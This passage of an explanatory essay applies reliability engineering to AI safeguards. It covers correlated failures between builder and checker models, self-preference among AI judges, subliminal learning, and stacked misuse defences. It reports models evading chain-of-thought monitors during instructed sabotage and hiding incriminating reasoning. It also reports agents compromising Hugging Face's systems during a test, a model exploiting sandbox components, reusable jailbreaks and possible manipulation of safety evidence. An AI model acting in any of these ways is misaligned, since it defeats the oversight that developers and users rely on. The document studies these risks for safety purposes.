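Gorbett and colleagues got the verdicts by applying simple classifiers to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, r also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

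The formula shows why the gain is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while r stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. A buyer may therefore gain more from a better second model than from one of a different family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

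Even this experiment differs from monitoring for hazards, because Gorbett and colleagues told the models exactly which claim to judge. A monitor may have to notice one dangerous step in a long record of harmless ones. Benchmarks also weight every question equally, but real demands differ in frequency and an attacker can choose them.

The joint error rates from these tests therefore cannot substitute for the joint PFD of two AI safeguards, and nobody knows whether they would overstate or understate it. Two models that both get an article of Colombian law wrong may each detect that a command would delete a hospital's records, while two that rarely share a wrong answer on a science test may both allow the command.

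## When one AI model checks another

A developer who has one model write code and another review it gives the two models different jobs, so counting the questions that both get wrong doesn't measure how much the review protects. A flaw reaches the user only if the builder (the model that does the work) makes it and the checker (the model that reviews the work) misses it. Ghanem writes the probability of such an escape as:

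P(escape) = P(builder makes a flaw) × P(checker misses a flaw) + covariance

The same covariance term keeps separately written programs from failing independently. Ghanem expects it to be positive for related models because a builder produces a flawed line when its training makes that line look likely to be right, and a checker with the same training will tend to rate the line the same way.

### Measuring ρ for a builder and a checker

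Ghanem proposes testing the checker on two sets of flaws: those the builder makes and those testers seed independently of it. In a hypothetical example, the builder completes 1,000 tasks and introduces a flaw in 50 of them.

| Source of the flaws | Flaws | Checker's misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Independent seeding | 200 | 20 | 10% |

If the checker missed the builder's flaws as rarely as the seeded ones, five flaws would escape. In fact 20 do, so:

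ρ = 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 4

Dividing the 40% miss rate by the 10% miss rate gives the same answer. The estimate is rough because there are so few flaws, and its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.8.

The result also depends on which flaws the testers seed. If their flaws are crude and the builder's are subtle, any checker will miss more of the builder's, and ρ will exceed 1 even for an unrelated model. Running an unrelated checker on both sets would reveal this. If its ratio were 3, most of the original pair's ratio of 4 would reflect the difference in difficulty between the two sets rather than anything the pair shares.

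A checker with a low ρ can still miss most flaws. ρ can't exceed one divided by the miss rate on seeded flaws, so a checker that misses 80% of them has a ρ of at most 1.25. The owner therefore needs the miss rates as well as their ratio. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again whenever either model changes, and separately for each class of fault, since a checker may be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on access rules.

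### Six things a pair can share

Ghanem lists six things that can link the errors of a builder and a checker. Changing vendors fully alters only one of them.

| What the pair may share | Example of a joint failure | Does a change of vendor alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both treat a common insecure pattern as normal code | Usually not, because vendors train on overlapping public text and code |
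| Model lineage, such as base weights or a common teacher | Both make nearly identical errors | Partly, because two vendors may adapt the same base model |
| Training procedure and vendor | The checker favours the builder's habits | Yes |
| Tools and prompts | One wrong instruction misleads both | No |
| Verification method | Both judge by learned patterns | No, if the new checker is also a language model |
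| The specification | Both accept code that meets a mistaken requirement | No |

Ghanem argues for the list but ran no experiment to measure how much each item adds to ρ. There is some evidence for individual items. On training data, Ghanem cites an analysis by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.

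*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models that monitor actions in coding and tool use. The monitors more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action did not by itself have this effect. A test on prepared examples can therefore make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when it reviews its own actions in deployment.

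Starting a new conversation for the review is an easy precaution, but it may not help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews in the original conversation with reviews in a fresh one. On a score that combines errors found with false findings, the fresh reviews got 28.6% and the others 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

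Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this tendency grew with a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements could count correct judgments as self-preference, since a judge that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right.

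Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from four vendors answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does not fix it.

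The preference extends to models of the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older open-weight model families judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none when each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for other families, because Qwen's answers were better. With the answers held fixed, both had a bias of 7.6 points. Same-family text was also more predictable to the judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

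Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even if those models come from a different family. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether the free-text answers of 39 models were correct. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to be similar to a good judge, and when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. They could not show that similarity causes the higher scores. They also found that models' errors become more alike as the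 models become more capable, which suggests that, if similarity does raise scores, judges will become more lenient towards one another.

Tests have had mixed results on whether AI judges favor responses from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found no significant preference in three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), which concerns child safety, found a modest preference, with judges less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

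None of these studies can separate favouritism from shared belief. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose will write it and later approve it, even without favouritism. Either cause lets flaws through, but instructions to be impartial could at best correct the favouritism.

### Ten models review one another's code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) comes closest to measuring ρ. Ten models each reviewed code written by all ten, without knowing which model had written it. The code included 109 wrong implementations from each model, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Each model had submitted its wrong implementations as finished, without catching the errors.

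| Reviewer | Accepts its own wrong code | Accepts other models' wrong code | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% | 1.6–2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% | 1.0 |

The other four models showed no clear difference. These values of ρ are approximate because the comparison uses other models' natural flaws instead of seeded ones.

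The GPT models' ratios probably reflect general leniency toward their own code more than a shared blind spot. They accepted 30 to 36 percentage points more of their own wrong code than of other models', but also 27 to 31 points more of their own correct code. GLM-5.3's ratio of 1.0 does not show that its errors as author and reviewer are independent, because it accepted 94% of other models' wrong code and could hardly have accepted more of its own.

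All ten models were poor reviewers of this code, averaging 53% accuracy when half the items were correct. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct code from incorrect code, but it still accepted 77% of the incorrect code. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the incorrect code, but it rejected 58% of the correct code. The miss rate and false-alarm rate matter more than ρ to an owner choosing among these reviewers.

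### Traits that pass through training data

A checker may also acquire a builder's traits in training. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it write sequences of numbers. They then filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers does not. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated this experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Cloud and colleagues also reported that students can acquire a tendency towards misaligned behaviour in the same way.

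The replication confirmed the main result, but the effect varied widely between models. A student based on Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students based on Ministral, a European model, hardly changed.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats appeared in 87% of answers with the smallest add-on and in 3% after full training. But they could also strengthen the effect in other ways, such as by using more training data, so it does not depend on that one method.

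Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. They explain that when both start from the same weights, imitating the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. Later work found that this is a strong tendency but not a strict rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points, though one reached 61.

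The same pattern holds for a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student's accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8% after training on the answers of a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

A company could therefore weaken a checker by training it on the output of a builder that shares its base model, and inspecting the training data might not reveal the problem. None of these experiments measured whether a checker that inherits a trait from a builder misses more of that builder's flaws. But they give an owner good reason to ask which base model a checker comes from and which other models' output it was trained on.

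### A reviewer from another model family

Adding a different model catches some additional errors, as it does on question benchmarks, although models from separate vendors still share many errors there. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The improvement may not have come from using two different models, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A weak outside model did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

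Which model writes and which reviews can matter more than the difference between them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a finished program.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
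| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. With Claude's review, GPT-5.5 did much better, but still slightly worse than Claude alone. Unlike a reviewer that can only block work, one that may rewrite it can add flaws.

Repeating a review does not replace using a better reviewer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT model audit 110 flawed programs written by a Claude model, all of which had passed the visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the flawed programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16% of correct programs. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each flawed program, eight would have caught about 60%.

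Dong also tried a stronger model from the builder's own vendor, which caught only 3.6%. This is weak evidence for changing vendors, because the same-vendor model also flagged far fewer correct programs and Dong ran it with different sampling settings. Counting minor findings as well as blocking ones reversed the order, with 59.1% for the same-vendor model and 34.5% for the other. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how serious a finding has to be before it counts.

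### Rule-based analysers and proof checkers

A rule-based analyser applies fixed tests, such as whether a program reads outside its memory or whether a figure in a report matches its source. It doesn't depend on what a language model has learned to treat as normal, so it changes the fifth item on Ghanem's list. But Ghanem notes that an analyser finds only the faults its rules describe and misses errors in business rules or access rights that can be recognised only by knowing what somebody intended.

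In Dong's tests of scientific reports, rule-based checks flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the results file or the log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log agreed on a wrong result. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly identified the fault in 21.

In a test on datasets, a rule-based validator and an AI model came close to failing independently. Of 140 faulty items, the validator missed 48 and the model missed 75. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about 26 of the same items (48 × 75 / 140). They both missed 28, so the ratio of actual to expected overlap, ρ, was about 1.1. Dong chose which faults to inject, so another mix could give a different ratio. Still, this result is much better support for combining two checkers than the fact that they come from different vendors.

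The benefit of running tests depends on who writes them. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a specification alone, the tests rejected a correct human implementation in 44% to 70% of cases. If a model misreads the specification, its tests can repeat the mistake, and running them then gives no independent evidence.

A proof checker goes further by verifying each step of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It rejects an invalid step no matter which model wrote the proof. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof. The proof covers every input, not only those somebody tested, but it relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system. It also can't correct a mistaken specification, such as the 20-bar limit described earlier or a model's wrong translation of an owner's request into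 formal terms.

### People who judge before seeing the verdict

People learn differently from models, so their errors may overlap less with a builder's. Ghanem cites indirect evidence from image recognition, where altered pictures that reliably fool classifiers affect people much less, and mainly when they have very little time to look. But a reviewer who first reads "no problems found" may look less carefully. Suppose a model and a person each miss 20% of flaws when they work separately. If their errors were independent, 4% of flaws would get past both. If the person instead misses half the flaws that the model has already approved, 10% get through, and ρ is 2.5.

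Ghanem therefore recommends that people record a judgement before they see the machine's verdict. The support for this is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that people relied less on the machine when they had to form a view first. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Whether the order of judgement changes a reviewer's ρ has not been tested. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) uses a design that would suit such a test, although it uses a small language model instead of people. Each reviewer answers once alone and once after seeing the answer under review, which shows how often seeing that answer turns a correct judgement into a wrong one.

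Recording a judgement first doesn't make a reviewer competent or attentive. Ghanem suggests mixing known flaws into the work and tracking how many each person catches. A reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is probably not reviewing its work. Human review is also slow, and someone who has to approve hundreds of changes a day will stop reading them closely, even if they have to record their own judgement first.

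People are most useful where the specification itself is in doubt. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 of Dong's flawed programs. In 44 of these, two model raters judged that the specification did not settle the behaviour the hidden tests required, although one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. Another model, an analyser or a proof checker has nothing to check such a program against. A human reviewer working only from the same text will have the same difficulty, so the review has to include someone who knows what the program is for and has authority to change the specification.

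## How much credit stacked AI safeguards could be given

A company that offers a language model to the public usually combines several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on the conversation and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". How much safety this creates depends on how often a single request gets past every layer.

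### What developers claim for their layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The safeguards combine trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of misuse. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

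OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer, because they target the model without the production classifiers. Even with a separate score for the classifiers, an analyst would still need to know how many of the requests that get past the model's refusals also get past the classifiers.

For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, and similar to keeping two programming teams apart. But in the experiments with separately written programs, keeping the teams apart did not make failures independent, and OpenAI's statement doesn't include a measurement of how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

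Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists protections against users who want help with chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers, access controls, red-teaming (hired or invited attacks on the system) and threat intelligence. Its standard for the industry is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. To meet it, developers would probably need a strong case that their measures are hard to circumvent reliably. The standard applies to the measures as a whole, with no requirement to assess how far their failures overlap.

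Anthropic's researchers have tested layers together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity with external classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Testing the combination is the right approach because it doesn't require assuming independence. But the result can't be converted into a PFD, because the hours of red-teaming don't tell us the number of demands, and an attack that got full answers to five of the eight questions would not have counted as a success.

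Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind appealed to defence in depth against misuse in its 2025 account of technical safety. The practice is widespread. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation group METR found measures to limit harm after release in 12 developers' policies.

Lists of safeguards can make a stack seem to have more layers than it does. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, identifies five current practices: filtering the training data, safety training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Evaluation helps a developer decide whether to release a model and how to protect it, but it doesn't stop a request. Crediting it as a fifth layer would be like crediting both a relief valve and its inspection.

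Layers can also address different events. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A research sandbox cannot stop a customer from misusing the released model, so an analyst should not multiply the sandbox's PFD by those of the later safeguards.

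### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examine overlap one step earlier, among techniques for making a model safe. They check seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The last column counts the conditions their table marks as a problem.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the higher-rated ones | 5 |
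| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and answers but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
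| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

Dangerous generalisation is the most common problem. A model may behave well in training and badly in new situations, and this affects every technique except Scientist AI. Four other conditions each affect four techniques:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training.
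- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.

Collusion between AI systems affects three techniques. The last condition, that developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety, affects only Scientist AI and iterated amplification.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques that fit most easily into current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure condition they identify for both. But they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and nobody has shown that the two techniques work together.

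Some entries in Dung and Mai's table are disputable even by their own account. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect to revise it as evidence arrives.

A table of this kind can identify possible common causes, but it can't show how strongly failures correlate. Suppose two techniques fail only under one shared condition, and fail independently when it holds. If the condition holds 10% of the time and each technique fails in half of those cases, each fails 5% of the time overall and they fail together 2.5% of the time. If the condition holds 50% of the time and each technique fails in a tenth of those cases, each still fails 5% of the time overall, but they fail together only 0.5% of the time. The table would look the same in both cases, although the coincident-failure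 ratio is 10 in the first and 2 in the second.

The choice of conditions also makes the techniques look more alike than a fuller list would. Dung and Mai deliberately selected general conditions and left out weaknesses specific to one technique, such as the possibility that people find falsehoods as persuasive as truths in a debate. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so the table doesn't cover much of what developers now stack around a released model.

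Their main point holds despite these objections. When ten techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of existing ones. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of cases. A second safeguard that also misses 10%, including half of those the first misses, would leave 5% uncovered. One that misses 30% but fails independently of the first would leave only 3%.

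### Three layers that each miss one case in ten

Suppose a developer has three layers of protection against misuse: trained refusals, a classifier that reads the conversation, and account monitoring that lets staff suspend a user before harm occurs. Suppose also that each layer misses one dangerous case in ten. The figure for refusals is close to Astra's 8.5% on the cybersecurity jailbreaks, but the other two are invented.

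Let q be each layer's miss rate and β the fraction of its misses that come from a cause that defeats all three. The beta-factor model then gives:

P(all three miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]³

| Shared fraction β | Shared causes | Coinciding separate misses | All three miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 0.0020 | 510 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00073 | 0.0107 | 93 |
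| 50% | 0.05 | 0.00013 | 0.0501 | 20 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

If only 1% of each layer's failures are shared, the risk reduction factor of three layers is half what it would be if they were independent. At 10%, adding a fourth layer of the same quality raises the factor only from 93 to 99, while halving the shared fraction raises it to about 170. At 50%, the second and third layers together only double the protection that the first provides alone.

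As with redundant sensors, a shared cause may defeat only some of the layers. If the refusals and the classifier share half their misses but account monitoring fails independently of both, the probability that all three miss is 0.0525 × 0.1 = 0.00525. The factor is then about 190 instead of 20. Finding out which layers share causes is therefore more useful than agreeing on one β for the stack.

A developer could measure how often the refusals and the classifier miss the same attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, the refusals would miss about 100. The classifier would miss about 10 of those 100 if the two layers were independent, about 18 if β were 10%, and about 53 if β were 50%.

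The classifier's overall miss rate is harder to measure, because a classifier that checks answers has nothing harmful to detect when the model refuses. Testers would need a version of the model without refusal training, like the "helpful-only" versions OpenAI already uses to test dangerous capabilities. Account monitoring would need a different test, since it looks for patterns over many requests.

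A system can also have more checks than layers. OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor Astra's internal activity and pause a reply that may be about to become harmful, while a separate check examines the content. If a system like this blocks a reply only when both checks flag it, it resembles a 2oo2 arrangement. With two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful replies, it would miss 19%, so the second check earns no credit as an extra layer.

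Industrial limits would allow much less credit than a factor of 1,000. If the developer's whole system counts as one process control system, clause 9 of IEC 61511 would allow a factor of 100, and the UK nuclear regulator's limits would allow about 10. Neither rule applies to a chatbot, so these figures only indicate how engineers treat layers that share about as much.

### What the layers share

Clause 9's questions about sensors, processors and engineering tools have counterparts for AI safeguards. These answers assume that one company runs all three layers.

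| Is it shared? | Refusals and classifier | Account monitoring and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, if the classifier reads the main model's internal activity or comes from the same base model | Yes, if a related model reads the conversations, but not for payment or log-in records |
| Data | Often, if the same known attacks train both | Partly, because monitoring can also use account histories |
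| Vendor | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Yes, if one team decides what to forbid | Yes, if staff who review alerts apply the same policy |
| Update path | Yes, if a new model also requires a new classifier | Only if one release system controls all three |

As Ghanem's list of shared features implies, buying the classifier from another vendor would change only some of these answers.

The policy on what to forbid plays the same role as the shutdown limit in the vessel example. OpenAI trains Astra to withhold what its safety policies disallow, and uses monitors to block replies that violate them. If the policy wrongly treats a dangerous procedure as harmless, the refusals and the monitors can both work perfectly and still let it through. Staff who review accounts under the same policy would probably let it through too.

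One layer can also depend on another's output. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more when an account looks risky. Suppose monitoring flags nine in ten malicious accounts, and the refusals miss 8% of dangerous requests from flagged accounts and 28% from unflagged ones. The refusals' average miss rate is then 10%, and multiplying it by monitoring's 10% gives 1%. But both layers fail together 2.8% of the time, because the refusals are weakest where monitoring has failed. The adjustment is still a good idea, but the developer can't justify multiplying the two averages.

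Some layers don't apply to every user. Anthropic lets trusted users get exemptions from its classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI's access scheme for security professionals raised Astra's completion rate on one kind of exploit-writing task from 2.4% to 92%. Defenders need this access, but OpenAI's threat model includes the theft of a trusted user's account. When analyzing such a theft, the analyst should credit only the layers that still apply to the account, just as a plant owner should not credit a bypassed device.

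A layer must also act in time to prevent harm. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor can send an alert about some requests made through one of OpenAI's APIs, but it cannot pause the conversation there. If an agent can delete a database in two seconds, an alert read a minute later should get no credit for preventing the deletion.

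These unauthorised actions need a separate analysis from misuse. When a user asks for something dangerous, the model's training is a layer of protection. When the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested, the failure of its training started the event. An analyst then cannot credit the training as a layer of protection, just as they cannot credit a control system with stopping a failure that it caused.

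The remaining layers may also depend on the model. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. Astra also did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it respects safety restrictions, so the same update improved one layer while weakening the evidence available to another.

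The evidence that each layer works can also have a common cause of error. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. If one compromised model graded the tests of the refusals, the classifier and the monitor, it could make all three look reliable.

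### The case against borrowing the numbers

Industrial PFDs do not account for attackers, who can keep trying and improve after each failure, as the Triton intruders did. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will hold against "continually adaptive attackers".

A factor of 1,000 would apply to each attempt, so an attacker could raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a factor of 93, the chance would reach 50% after about 64 attempts. Account monitoring may stop the attacker sooner, but only if it can connect the attempts, and OpenAI recognises that a user can spread steps across sessions and accounts.

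Attempts are not independent either. OpenAI is less concerned about one biological answer getting past one layer, because it hypothesises that a weapon-maker would need repeated, tailored help. Suppose a project needs ten answers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting through. If those chances are independent and the attacker tries once for each answer, the chance of getting all ten is one in ten billion. If the attacker instead has a one-in-ten chance of finding a jailbreak that works on all ten requests, the chance is one in ten. This explains why developers focus so much on reusable jailbreaks.

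Models also change much faster than valves, so a miss rate from one version is weak evidence about the next. Refusal rates on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests rose from 59% to 91.5% between two models, though the comparison probably favours the newer one. OpenAI says it expects older models to score lower on its fixed jailbreak tests, since attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the improvement more credible.

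There is also no stable set of demands over which to average a miss rate. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe biological prompts, but failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The prompts differ in difficulty as well as subject. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

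Recorded failures are too few to establish how much credit stacked safeguards could be given. In the most prominent case, OpenAI agents that were meant to be completing a cybersecurity test compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes from later testing that its production safeguards would have prevented this, which suggests they were not in place for that test. The incident is therefore evidence about gaps in coverage more than about how often active layers fail together. OpenAI also cautions in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

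To show with 95% confidence that the whole stack misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 attacks without a miss. The test attacks would have to resemble what real attackers will try, which no developer knows.

### Caps and stated assumptions

These objections are good reasons to reject a claim of 1,000, but they don't rule out numerical limits. Nuclear regulators also lack reliable failure rates for software, so they cap the credit or assume the software fails. A cap depends on a judgement about how much credit the evidence can support, which is easier to defend than a precise failure rate.

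A safety argument without numbers can still assume independence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. A developer who concludes that its safeguards do so because it has three imperfect layers has implicitly assumed that the layers rarely fail together. Stating a β of 10% lets a critic ask for the evidence and calculate what happens if the true value is 50%. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it had an opportunity to ask for a stated β.

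The assumptions could be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

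To make a useful claim, a developer would specify the model version, the kinds of request and account, the layers that apply to them, and the largest plausible overlap between the layers' misses. For the illustrative stack, a developer who assumed that half the misses were shared could claim a factor of 20 against ordinary misuse. The developer would have to revise the claim if later tests showed more overlap, or if an update changed the refusals or the classifier.

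But even a capped credit can be too high. A factor of 10 means that the stack stops nine attempts in ten, which is false for somebody who already has a method that defeats every layer. In that scenario, an analyst should give the stack no credit (a factor of 1) and ask what else would prevent the harm. For a cyberattack, this might be a quick software fix or a manual control at the target. For a biological weapon, it might be the difficulty of obtaining materials or early detection of an outbreak.

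The two scenarios should not simply be averaged. Suppose 99% of dangerous requests come from casual users, and the stack misses 1 in 100 of these, a reduction factor of 100. The other 1% come from attackers who defeat every layer. The average miss rate is 0.0199, a factor of about 50, but the stack gives no protection against the attackers, who may include nearly all the people capable of causing a catastrophe.

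### Standards for AI in safety functions

International standards bodies have started to address AI in safety functions. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes the properties and risk factors of such systems and the available methods and processes. It distinguishes three uses: using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect against AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design or develop safety functions.

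ISO/IEC is developing a follow-up series, TS 22440. Part 1, which it registered in May 2024, will contain requirements. The proposed scope of Part 2, which ISO/IEC describes as guidance, keeps the three uses and also covers details specific to machine learning and how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

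The three uses help sort the safeguards in a stack. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers is most like AI inside a safety function. A fixed spending limit that an AI purchasing agent cannot change is most like a conventional function guarding an AI system. If the developer has the main model write the code for its own monitor, the third use also applies, and the model's mistakes may end up in the safeguard meant to catch them.

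A conventional layer can reduce risk much more than another classifier can. With a β of 50%, the three-layer stack has a risk reduction factor of 20, and adding a fourth AI layer with the same shared causes of failure would leave it at about 20. Adding an independent conventional barrier that failed one time in ten would raise the factor to 200.

However, that barrier has to withstand the model. OpenAI gave Astra 22 software components like those it uses to contain or filter programs, and Astra found and exploited flaws in ten of them, compared with one for its predecessor. OpenAI says further barriers surround the components it actually uses and that its security does not depend on those components alone. But if a model can break a software barrier, making the model more capable can weaken the barrier and the AI monitor at the same time.
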